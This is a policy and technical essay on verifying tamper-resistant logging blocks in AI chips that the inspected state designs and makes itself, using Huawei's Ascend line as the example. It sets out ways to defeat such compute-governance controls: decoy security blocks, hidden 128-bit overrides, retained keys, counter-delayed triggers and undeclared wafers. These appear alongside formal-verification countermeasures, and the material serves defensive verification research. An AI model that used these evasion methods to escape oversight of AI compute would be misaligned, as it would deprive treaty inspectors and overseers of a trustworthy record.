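# Verifying governance features in AI chips that the inspected state designs and makes itself

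## What has to be verified, and why home-made chips make it harder

A governance feature is a function built into an AI chip that lets someone other than the chip's owner check or limit what the owner does with it. AI chips are the specialised processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running large AI models. Researchers usually call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds: reports on the work a chip has done, proof of which chips connect to one another, proof of where a chip is, and licences that a chip needs in order to run. Researchers focus on chips because they are physical. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with a large power supply.

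Rival states might want such a feature for the same reason they have wanted to count each other's missiles. Two governments may both want nobody to release a dangerous model untested, yet each may fear that the other will sign an agreement and then secretly break it. Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and note that new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. The nuclear record gives some grounds for optimism. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system of each of the three treaty families he reviewed. But his optimism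 about AI treaties depends on someone first developing secure and affordable ways to inspect the chips themselves.

Chip verification does not appear on any official US-China agenda that the press has reported. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a shared position that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

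### The example: a signed log of large workloads

An agreement might require every AI chip in a data centre to contain a security block, a small part of the chip that holds a secret key, checks the firmware (the chip's lowest-level software) at start-up, and signs a log of large workloads. The state that wants assurance is the inspecting side, and the state that owns the chips is the inspected side; the literature calls them verifier and prover. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state would be both. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) have in mind large workloads that run on thousands of chips for several months. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is a working paper from RAND, the US policy research institute, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

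Baker and colleagues sketch how such a log could work. When the chip powers up, the security block lets only approved system software run, a check known as secure boot. An operator who loads a job declares whether it is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the model and data will sit. The system software compares that declaration with the code and data it observes, and signs a certificate of the result with the chip's key. Because an operator might delete an incriminating certificate, the chip also counts the certificates it issues, in storage where the count can only increase. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with its count and returns both. If the count is 212 and the operator has handed over 209 certificates, three are missing. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.

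Nobody yet knows how to recognise model weights and data that an operator has disguised as something else, so this part of the scheme would remain unsolved even on a perfect chip. The rest of the scheme depends on the chip's hardware. A valid signature shows only that somebody with the key signed the message. Inspectors would still have to verify that the key exists only inside the security block, that the chip cannot compute without the block, and that the counter counts everything.

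### From code to chip

A chip design goes through several forms before the chip is made, and different people can change it in each. Engineers at the design firm start with RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. They write part of it and buy the rest as ready-made blocks, so their suppliers can tamper with the design as easily as they can. Cheating takes the least effort at this stage, since a few extra lines could make the security block accept a second signing key.

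Synthesis software turns the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. The designer's staff can edit the netlist directly, and a vendor or intruder who controls the software could alter its output. Around this stage, engineers also add test circuitry that exposes the chip's internal state to the factory's testers. This circuitry is legitimate, but it can leak a secret key if it stays active in the finished product. Other software then produces the layout by placing standard cells (small ready-made circuits, such as a single gate) and drawing the wires between them. The result is a file of the shapes on every layer. The factory handles this file, and layout contractors may too. The factory often supplies the cells and memory blocks, and may merge their final shapes into the file.

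A mask shop, sometimes a department of the factory, converts the layout into masks, the stencils that print each layer. It first adjusts the shapes to print correctly at very small sizes, so even a mask that nobody has tampered with does not exactly match the layout. The mask makers can add or cut a wire. The factory then prints layer upon layer onto a silicon wafer, and its engineers can swap a mask for only some lots of wafers, or change the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing any outlines. An assembly firm cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and packages them with memory, and could substitute one die for another. In many designs, somebody also writes a unique secret key into each chip during testing and could keep a copy.

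The firmware goes in last. Baker and colleagues note that the earliest start-up code often sits in read-only memory that forms part of the silicon, so nobody can correct it afterwards. Whoever holds the signing key, normally the company that sold the chip, can replace the rest of the firmware at any point in the chip's life.

A change made at one stage carries through to all the later ones. Comparing the silicon with the layout will reveal a wire added at the factory, but not a second key that the designer wrote into the RTL, because the netlist, layout, masks and silicon will all contain it.

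### Whom the inspecting side can trust

How much of this chain needs checking therefore depends on who controls the two ends of it.

| Designer | Factory | What the inspecting side can compare the chip with | What it still has to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | The maker's own records and signatures | Accidental flaws, and tampering after delivery |
| Trusted | Untrusted | The designer's layout | The above, plus changes to masks, wafers or packages |
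| Untrusted | Untrusted | Only the design that the inspected side hands over | The above, plus anything hidden in the design itself |

If the inspecting side trusts the chip's designer and factory, its main concern is the customer. The United States would be in roughly this position if it checked Nvidia chips made by an allied factory and bought by a foreign company.

Hardware security researchers more often assume a trusted designer and an untrusted factory. A firm sends its layout abroad and wants to know whether the chips that come back contain a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to the circuit. It can check them against a golden reference, a design it trusts. It can also avoid the problem by paying for a factory it trusts, as the US Defense Department does through its Trusted Foundry Program.

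An inspecting side can take neither course if its rival designs and makes its own chips, as China does with Huawei's Ascend line. It has no golden reference, only a document from the state it is inspecting. Baker and colleagues describe the extra work this creates. The inspecting side has to establish that the claimed design contains no backdoor, as well as that the chip matches the claim. It needs assurance about how the secret keys were generated, and a way to revoke the designer's usual power to approve firmware. It also needs reference measurements for honest firmware, which the two sides might have to produce together. The performance figures become doubtful too, which matters if inspectors use chip-hours to estimate how much computing took place, because a chip that runs faster than its data sheet states can do more computing than they estimate.

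Baker and colleagues think these problems may be solvable, but wrote in early 2025 that little or no work was being done on most of the specific research questions. One government might direct the designer, factory, cloud provider and user to collude, and several of the security experts Baker's team interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally study. If a method for finding trojans relied on a chip or layout known to be free of them, its published success rate therefore does not carry over to cases where nobody has one.

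### Four ways to cheat

The inspected state could break the logging agreement by making some chips without a security block, or with circuitry that looks like one but does nothing. This is the crudest violation and the easiest to detect, provided an inspector gets to open one of those chips.

The state could also build a working security block and bypass it. Baker and colleagues warn that an open-source security block might be a decoy, properly made but not functionally connected to the rest of the chip. Such a block would answer every query correctly while the computing cores started up by another path. The bypass could also be outside the AI chip, since a doctored CPU (the general-purpose processor that assigns the work) could send the chip instructions that never reach the log. An inspector who examines only the block will find nothing wrong, so the inspection has to cover the block's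 connections to the rest of the chip and the machines around the chip.

A hidden override is harder to find, because the block governs the chip until someone sends it a secret signal. Suppose the signal is one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, and a tester who tried a billion every second for a year would cover roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ of them, or one in 10²². Random testing therefore has almost no chance of finding the override, and inspectors have to look for the circuit that recognises the number, in the design or in the silicon. An override can also work without any extra circuit. If whoever installed the secret key kept a copy, the inspected side can sign any log it likes.

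In the remaining case, every chip that reaches the inspectors is compliant, and the violation is in chips from other wafers. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Baker recounts that the non-proliferation system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Non-compliant chips could also share a data centre with compliant ones and exchange data among themselves without logging it. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips should require a signed certificate from their neighbours before cooperating with them. This would protect only clusters that contain some compliant chips, so inspectors also need a sound sampling method and a way to tie each chip in use to the population they sampled.

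### Disclose, authenticate, test, fix

Baker and colleagues divide securing a verification system into four steps, which they apply to every layer from application software down to the hardware. The inspected side discloses the design. The inspecting side confirms that the disclosed design is the real one, then searches it for weaknesses, and the parties deal with any that are found. Each step depends on the one before, since even a flawless design review is of little use if the chip contains a different design.

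Disclosure can mean using open-source components, publishing the relevant parts of a proprietary design, or letting the other side analyse the design without keeping it. Chip companies would resist all of these. Baker and colleagues think the loss may be smaller than it looks, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, but that reason doesn't apply to a company whose designs are still secret.

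To authenticate a hardware design, inspectors have to compare the layout found in the chip with the disclosed layout, and the disclosed layout with the disclosed netlist. They also have to look for analogue additions that no netlist would list. The established method for the first comparison is delayering, in which a laboratory strips a chip one layer at a time and images each layer with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). This destroys the chip, so it works only on a sample. Inspectors might instead watch the manufacturing. For the second comparison, they could trace the circuit from the images, or rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. However, the design software does not always give the same result twice and can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores on a single design. The chip's own software is easier to authenticate, because secure boot can verify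 it once the hardware and firmware underneath are sound. Start-up firmware is harder because it reports on itself, so a malicious version could report that all is well. Inspectors may have to image the memory that stores it.

Testing for weaknesses covers accidental flaws as well as planted ones, and here a home-made chip is only part of the trouble. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to confidence in the security features of AI chips, and the untrusted supply chain is one of them. The others would remain if the designer were entirely honest:

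- The track record is mixed. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, although public methods for breaking into iPhones have become much rarer.
- Chip companies seldom invite leading outside researchers to attack their products, and Nvidia's AI chips lack a region given over solely to security.
- Security can cost speed and delay a release, and customers pay for speed.
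- The chips sit in buildings that the inspected side controls, which gives it time and physical access.
- Nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture.

A home-made chip may well do worse on the first two counts, since fewer outsiders will have had one to attack. The remedies are formal verification (a mathematical proof that a circuit has a stated property), attacks by hired experts and ordinary test cases. Baker and colleagues class all three as technically ambitious if the aim is strong assurance. Formal verification is hard to apply to complex designs, which favours a small, separate security block over one spread through the chip.

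Flaws that tests find in software, and sometimes in firmware, are straightforward to fix, since a patch or the revocation of a key may be enough. If the flaw is in the circuit, the parties can replace the chip, stop using it, or keep it and rely on other evidence. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s, about as many data-centre chips as were shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. They expect that without a major effort the security features now going into AI chips will have flaws that can't be repaired, though they allow that existing features might prove good enough. The prospect of such flaws is their main reason for also considering separate monitoring devices, which a state could replace without scrapping the chips.

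## Who makes each part of a Chinese AI accelerator

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chip companies produce. An inspector in China would therefore encounter Huawei's Ascend chips more often than any other domestic AI chip. HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, designs them, and other companies do most of the manufacturing.

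The current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. Huawei built the 950PR for recommendation systems and for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads its prompt. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory and suits training and the later stage of inference, in which the model writes its answer. In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised the next generation, the Ascend 960, for late 2027 with twice the computing power. Huawei has since moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027 and set the 960PR for the third, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

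An accelerator sold as one chip is a package of several dies. Epoch AI describes two compute dies at the centre of the 950, with memory around them. A purported photograph of the 950PR also shows what look like input-output dies, which carry data to and from other chips. Their origin is less well documented than that of the compute dies, but inspectors would still need to check them, because unlogged traffic between chips would pass through them.

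### Dies from Taiwan in the older chips

The best evidence on who makes Ascend dies comes from teardowns of the previous generation. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for clients, examined the Ascend 910B in 2024 and its successor, the 910C, in 2025 (TechInsights, 2025). Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights found compute dies made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples of the 910C.

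US export rules had been meant to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through an intermediary called Sophgo. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays a figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, whose sources estimated that Huawei obtained more than two million 910B dies, enough for a million 910Cs, which use two each. But analysts cited in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* (2025) put the stockpile at nearly three million dies.

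These teardowns are encouraging in that an outside laboratory identified the factory without the designer's help. But identifying which factory made a chip is much easier than confirming what its circuits do. The Sophgo purchases also show that a factory's order records can list the wrong customer.

Inspectors also cannot tell from the name on the package which die is inside. Epoch AI writes that many of Huawei's 910C dies reportedly came from TSMC, so others may have come from elsewhere. Each factory has its own standard cells and design rules, so two factories normally cannot print the same layout, and inspectors might need two reference layouts for one product. TSMC may still hold the layout file it received for its dies, and a government on good terms with Taiwan could compare that file with whatever Huawei disclosed.

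### SMIC and the current compute dies

Huawei now depends mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of logic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) and Epoch AI both report that SMIC makes the 950 on a process it calls N+3. N+3 is a 7-nanometre-class process that does not use the extreme-ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy. Xu confirms that the 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die. One design review could therefore cover both, although their packages would need separate checks.

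Public teardowns of chips made on the N+3 process have so far been of a phone processor, the Kirin 9030. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, took one apart and found that its closest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart from centre to centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*. If the wires and gaps are equally wide, an inspector's microscope would have to distinguish lines about 16 nanometres wide on this process.

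Outsiders know much less about SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work. TechInsights concluded from its own Kirin teardown that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips because too many of the large dies would fail (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, March 2026). Huawei has shipped the 950 anyway, and said at its conference in September that systems built from it had entered large-scale commercial use (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). Low yield may have raised the cost without preventing production.

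Huawei also seems to have designed around the problem. Epoch AI estimates that each 950 compute die measures about 400 square millimetres, against about 665 in the 910C. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, and a die of area A₀ has yield Y₀, a die of area A has yield

Y = Y₀^(A/A₀).

Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Kirin dies work, at a die size of 137 square millimetres. This implies that 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same formula gives about 18% at 665 square millimetres and 35% at 400. Because the 70% is assumed, not measured, the comparison between sizes is more reliable than any single percentage.

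Low yield makes inspection harder as well as raising costs. If two in three dies are scrapped, a factory could divert working dies by recording them as failures, so inspectors who count dies would have to check the scrap too.

Huawei may be using pirated software to design its Ascend chips, which would make their layout harder to verify. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023) examined an earlier phone chip that HiSilicon designed and SMIC made. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely used pirated American software, because the United States had barred the vendors from renewing its licences since 2020. To rerun such software and check that it reproduces the layout, inspectors would need the same version and settings. Huawei might not want to say which it used, and the vendor would have little reason to help.

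### Memory, packaging and the rest of the machine

Training chips usually rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits beside the compute die. Xu announced two in-house memories for the 950, the cheaper HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and the faster HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, and called both HBM. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is HBM, because in the photograph it sits too far from the compute dies and its quoted speed is closer to that of the low-power memory in laptops and phones. Huawei has disclosed few production details. Epoch AI thinks the likely manufacturer is CXMT, China's largest memory maker, with a smaller firm, XMC, supplying some of the HBM for the 950DT.

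Epoch AI combines these clues into an estimate of the Ascend chips that Huawei will produce in 2026:

| Chip | Units | Compute dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | SMIC | Probably CXMT, not true HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | TSMC for many, from stockpile | Samsung stockpile and smuggled HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | SMIC | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | SMIC | Smuggled HBM |

The 1.5 million total matches a figure the Wall Street Journal reported, but Epoch AI calls the precise mix uncertain and its own smuggling estimate highly speculative. Other totals are lower. According to Particle.news, Bloomberg reported a forecast in 2025 of at most 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. At two compute dies per package, that would be enough for only about 800,000 packages.

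A packaging company then mounts the dies and memory together. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are China's established packaging firms, though Epoch AI does not attribute Ascend packaging to any of them. Some chips are also lost in packaging. TrendForce, again citing CSIS, reports that about 75% of 910Cs survive it, and Epoch AI assumes 80%.

Huawei designs most of what surrounds the package. It sells the 950PR on cards and in servers, and connects its chips through its own network protocol, UnifiedBus. Its largest announced system for the 950DT links up to 8,192 chips across 128 computing cabinets and 32 communications cabinets. The host processors can also be Huawei's own Kunpeng CPUs. In that case, an inspector checking whether a doctored CPU was bypassing the log would be asking the company that also designed the accelerator.

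The software is somewhat more open. Xu promised that Huawei would publish most of CANN, the layer that lets AI programs run on Ascend, by the end of 2025, with open interfaces for the compiler. Epoch AI confirms that Huawei has released many of the components. This could help inspectors who need to understand how a workload reaches the chip. But Xu did not mention the firmware inside the chip when he made the promise.

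### Security functions that Huawei documents

A logging agreement would be easier to implement if Ascend already contained a suitable security block. Huawei's public documents describe such a block more clearly in its other chips than in Ascend. Huawei's *Hardware RoT* covers Kunpeng CPUs and small server management chips. Both contain a hardware root of trust, a circuit on which all later security checks depend. The maker writes its keys into eFuses, tiny links that can be altered only once. The chip uses these keys for secure boot and to derive an identity from its secret and its firmware. Huawei claims that the CPU also resists attempts to read secrets from physical signals or to force errors in the circuit.

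Xu described the Kunpeng 950 as the first Kunpeng data-centre processor with confidential computing, which hides a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. Users can extend this protection to devices plugged into the server, and Huawei lists protecting AI models as one use. The description covers plug-in devices in general, so it does not establish that Ascend cards support the function.

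Researchers designed a security scheme for Ascend in 2024. It trusts only the accelerator and treats the whole host computer as hostile. A root of trust in the accelerator derives the keys for an encrypted channel, and the chip measures its firmware as it starts. Before receiving any data, the chip can give the owner of a model or dataset an attestation, a signed message that identifies the chip and the software it runs. This shows that the main parts of a security block could work on an Ascend chip, but not that Huawei ships them in the 950.

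The scheme also requires customers to trust Huawei, since it is designed to protect them from the machine's operator. In a treaty, the inspecting side would distrust both the operator and Huawei, along with any keys Huawei had installed.

### China's own certificate

China has begun to certify AI chips for security. On 26 May 2026, two state evaluation centres, one for information-technology security and one for the protection of secrets, published the first "secure and reliable" list to cover them. As Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, reports, it names nine chips from seven makers:

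- Huawei's HiSilicon: Ascend 310 and Ascend 910
- Alibaba's T-Head: Zhenwu M530 and M890
- Biren: 166
- Hygon: DCU-3G
- Iluvatar CoreX: KCC-V100X
- MetaX: MXC600
- Moore Threads: PH100

All nine chips received Level I certificates, and the certifying agencies have announced no higher certificate for an AI chip. None of the nine comes from Enflame, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin or Cambricon, which is probably Huawei's best-known domestic rival. The certificates last three years and help a product enter sensitive sectors. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) reports that government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure increasingly use the certification framework when they decide what to buy.

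Neither report describes the tests. DIGITIMES links the framework to supply-chain independence, security mechanisms and controllability, which a Chinese buyer would want to know about. A more detailed public text is the CyberSecurity Association of China's *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), a specification for AI accelerators in data centres. It sets requirements and test methods for hardware, interfaces, firmware, secure storage, cryptography, fault detection and data protection. There is no evidence that the two agencies used it for their list.

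A foreign state would learn little from the certificate. The evaluators work for the government whose compliance is in question, and their aim is to protect Chinese users. They might not count an override known only to Chinese authorities as a defect, though the inspecting state would consider it a violation. China has shown similar distrust of American assurances about Nvidia's chips. The certificate also applies to a product name, which in the Ascend 910 family can cover dies from different factories. The published list does not include the 950.

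The published test methods could be more useful than the certificate, because foreign specialists can read them, debate what they miss and run them on chips they choose themselves. If Chinese makers already prepare their products to pass these tests, the methods would give the two sides a starting point for a joint test.

### What inspectors would have to cover

The seven companies on the list and the three absent from it make ten design houses. Together they have at least 13 designs, counting the nine certified chips, the Ascend 950 and one product from each absent company. If all ten companies used the same security block, reviewers could study it once. But each company would connect the block to its own chips, and inspectors would have to check each connection for a bypass.

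There are fewer factories than designs, but the factories are harder to identify. SMIC makes the current Ascend compute dies, CXMT and XMC make memory, and other firms do the packaging. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is getting two dedicated chip factories whose ownership is unclear. Inspectors would need to know who runs those plants before they could ask to enter them.

SMIC makes enough chips that some could be hidden among the rest. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies the size of the 950's, of which roughly 50 would work at the illustrative 35% yield. If a fifth of the packages then fail, making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take a little over 50,000 wafers, or about 2,000 lots of 25. At half the yield, it would take twice as many. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to raise SMIC's output on its most advanced processes fivefold, to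 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000 a month, or 240,000 a year. On these rough figures, Ascend would use about a fifth of that output, so anyone monitoring the factory would have to pick out Ascend lots from a much larger number of lots of phone chips and other products.

The chips in use may be easier to find because they are concentrated. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, each of which can hold 384 chips.

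The designs will keep changing while governments negotiate. Huawei plans a new Ascend generation every year, with the 970 due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Epoch AI expects the 2030 model to stack two layers of logic, which would give inspectors two active circuits to take apart instead of one. A feature agreed in 2027 would probably come too late for the 960, whose circuits Huawei must largely have settled already, so the 970 would be the first realistic candidate. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 and 2026 total about 2.3 million Ascend chips, and new circuits can't be added to those chips.

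## Reviewing the design

If two governments agree on a security block for a future chip, such as Huawei's Ascend 970, reviewers from the inspecting side could start work long before a factory makes the chip, while the designers can still correct any flaws. They would study the design that the inspected side hands over and assess whether a chip made exactly to it would keep an accurate log.

### What the reviewers would receive

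| Item | What it contains | What reviewers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the chip and the block should do, in every operating mode | Turn its promises into exact statements that software can check |
| RTL | Code describing the circuit's behaviour at each clock tick | Search it for flaws and prove the statements |
| Netlist | The gates and their connections | Check that it computes the same thing as the RTL |
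| Layout | The shapes on every layer | Extract the circuit from the shapes and compare it with the netlist |
| Cell library | The shapes, transistors and stated function of each standard cell | Check that each cell does what the library claims |
| Verification records | The designer's tests, proofs, assumptions and known bugs | Repeat the important checks and look for anything skipped |

Reviewers can only prove that a circuit meets its written specification, so a vague specification weakens every later step. If the specification leaves out a debugging mode, for example, reviewers may not think to check whether the log still works in that mode.

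The verification records deserve the most suspicion, because a designer who planted a backdoor could easily have written tests that miss it. The records are mainly useful for the assumptions they contain, for example that a certain input never changes while the chip is running.

The designer may not have the right to share all of this material. Suppliers may own the RTL of the blocks they sold, and the factory often owns the cell library, so a review of an Ascend chip could need SMIC's consent as well as Huawei's.

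### Proving a property of the block

The agreement might promise that a chip runs only approved software. To check this, reviewers have to restate the promise in terms of particular signals. Let APPROVED be a signal that the security block sets to 1 after it has verified the firmware's signature, and let RUN be the signal that starts the computing cores. The statement becomes:

at every clock tick, if RUN = 1, then APPROVED = 1.

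Another statement, covering the log, would be that the counter goes up by one when the block signs a certificate and otherwise stays the same. Engineers call these statements security properties. *LASA* (2025), a paper on writing them with language models, defines them as rules about observable behaviour that a design must satisfy to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Formal verification software then tries to prove each property on the RTL. A state s is the content of every storage bit at one tick. Write I(s) if the chip can be in state s just after a reset, T(s, s′) if it can move from s to s′ in one tick, and P(s) if the property holds in s. In bounded model checking, a solver looks for a run of k ticks that ends in a violation:

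I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If the solver finds such a run, it prints the inputs that cause it.

A solver is much better than random testing at finding a hidden override triggered by a secret number. It treats the input as an unknown and solves for a value that makes RUN = 1 while APPROVED = 0, so the secret number appears in its answer.

However, as *Veri-Sure* (2026) notes, the method works only up to a fixed depth. A cheating designer could make the override ignore the secret number until a 40-bit counter has run out. That takes about 1.1 × 10¹² ticks, or 18 minutes at a billion ticks a second, and a check of a few hundred ticks would miss it. Reviewers can deal with this through induction, by proving that whenever the property holds in one state it also holds in the next:

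P(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ P(s′).

Together with a check of the reset states, this covers runs of any length. But the solver may start from a state that the real chip can never reach and report a false alarm. Engineers then have to supply invariants, which are facts that are true of every reachable state, and finding them takes skill and time.

If the override accepts firmware signed with a second, undisclosed key, the solver would have to forge a signature to trigger it, and would run out of time. Reviewers can avoid this by removing each signature checker from the model and letting its output take any value. The solver can then set the undisclosed checker's output to "valid" and show that RUN responds. Reviewers who haven't noticed the extra checker will see only a proof that never finishes, so they should treat an unexplained timeout as a warning.

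To show that the key doesn't leak, reviewers can compare two copies of the block that hold different keys and receive the same inputs. If any output other than a signature differs, information about the key is escaping. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes an information-flow check with the same aim, which found an unauthorised path from the registers of an encryption unit to a place that software could read. The paper's property checks also exposed faults in how secrets were wiped and in access to registers. The comparison doesn't cover signatures, and many signature schemes use a random number in which a malicious block could hide bits of the key, so reviewers also have to check how the block generates that number.

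### Following the proof down to the layout

A proof about the RTL does not cover the netlist until reviewers have shown that the two match. Equivalence-checking software joins the two circuits together, feeds them the same inputs and compares their outputs. If f is the RTL version of a piece of logic and g is the netlist version, the solver looks for an input x such that

f(x) ⊕ g(x) = 1,

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two sides differ. If no such x exists, the circuits are equivalent. This works directly for logic without memory. For a whole chip, the software pairs each storage bit in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist and compares the logic in between, which splits one huge problem into many small ones. Chip companies run this check routinely on large designs.

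Reviewers should still read the conditions attached to the result. Engineers often add test circuitry after the RTL is written, so they usually fix the test-mode signal at "off" for the comparison. The result then does not cover test mode, in which somebody might be able to read out the key or start the cores. Reviewers need a separate proof that nobody can enter test mode on a finished chip, or that entering it erases the secrets.

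Equivalence checking can also miss the loss of a safeguard. Security designers add redundancy so that an attacker who disturbs the chip, for example with a voltage spike, can't get past a check by flipping a single bit. Synthesis software may remove this redundancy as waste. The checker would pass the weakened netlist, because it behaves identically to the original design until someone disturbs the chip.

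To check the layout, software recognises the transistors and wires in the drawn shapes, builds a circuit from them and compares it with the netlist. Chip companies do this before they send a design to the factory, and call it a layout-versus-schematic check. The check relies on the cell library being correct. If the library describes a cell as an AND gate but its transistors do something else, the netlist and the layout can match even though the chip is wrong. Each cell is small enough to check completely, and one review of a library covers every chip that uses it.

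These checks assume that reviewers have clean design files. Determining whether a layout scanned from a chip matches the RTL is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem.

### Decoys and bypasses

All of these checks could succeed on a decoy, because the proof above concerns a signal named RUN and doesn't show that RUN is the only way to start the cores. A designer could start them by another route:

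- a command from the host CPU, or from another chip over the network
- one of the small processors that manage power, memory and scheduling inside the chip, which may have start-up code of their own
- the debugging port or the test circuitry
- the moments after power-up, before the block is working

Reviewers could look for such routes in the netlist of the whole chip. They would delete the gates through which the block gives permission, then search for any path signals could still take from the chip's inputs to the circuitry that feeds instructions to the cores. A computer can do this even for billions of wires, because the search needs to visit each wire only once. If no path remains, the netlist contains no bypass.

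In practice, many paths would remain, because data, clock and status signals legitimately need to reach the cores. Reviewers would have to prove that none of these paths can start a computation. A designer who wanted to pass the review could reduce this work by making the block necessary to the computation. For example, the cores might accept only encrypted instructions, with the decryption key held in the block. Bypassing the block would then require a second decryption circuit or a copy of the key, which gives reviewers something specific to look for.

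Controlling when the cores start is also not enough for a log, because an operator could get approval for a small job and then pass the chip further instructions disguised as data. Reviewers would need to show that the block, or software it has approved, records every instruction before it reaches a core.

The inspected side would have to disclose the circuitry that controls the cores and everything connected to it, which is much more than the governance block. A design that sends all work through a few points would reduce how much has to be disclosed and reviewed.

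### What proof can cover, and what AI adds

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes formal verification as an exhaustive guarantee over all the states and inputs that a formal model admits. A proof does not cover test mode if the model leaves it out, or a harmful behaviour that nobody wrote a property against. A block with 10,000 storage bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ conceivable states. Solvers don't check them one by one, but they can still fail to reach a result on a large and tangled design.

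Formal verification is feasible for small processors. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) covers a complete core, related to the one in the open-source security chip OpenTitan. A security block built around a core of that size is realistic to verify. Verifying every function of an AI accelerator in the same way is not, but the inspecting side doesn't need proof that the chip multiplies correctly. It only needs to know whether the chip can multiply without leaving a log entry.

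Much of the cost is expert labour. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) says the constraint on wider use is the effort of writing good properties and configuring the proof software. Language models now draft properties, invariants and proof strategies. In *From Language to Logic*, Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026) built an agent that studies a design, writes properties for it, and revises them in up to three rounds using feedback from JasperGold, a commercial prover.

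A language model's mistakes are more dangerous in properties than in invariants, because the prover will reject a false invariant but may accept a badly chosen property. For example, the property "whenever the chip enters audit mode, the counter locks" is true but useless if the chip can never enter audit mode. Engineers call this a vacuous proof, and *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists it among the weaknesses of properties written by language models, along with incomplete coverage. To check for this, reviewers can ask the solver for at least one run in which the chip enters audit mode. They can also plant faults in a copy of the design and see whether the properties catch them.

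AI systems can also search for flaws without proving anything. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of AI agents on open security designs. One agent summarises which parties are trusted in the design and which odd-looking code is deliberate protection. Others each examine a source file, a sceptical agent rejects weak findings, and another tries to reproduce the rest as working tests. One test used 34 security flaws in the core firmware of Caliptra, an open security block, that maintainers had fixed after the models' training data ended. The agents found 10 of these flaws when running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 on Gemini 4 Argon. They also found new flaws, including five in a $146 scan of about 23,500 lines of OpenTitan's RTL. Maintainers confirmed all five.

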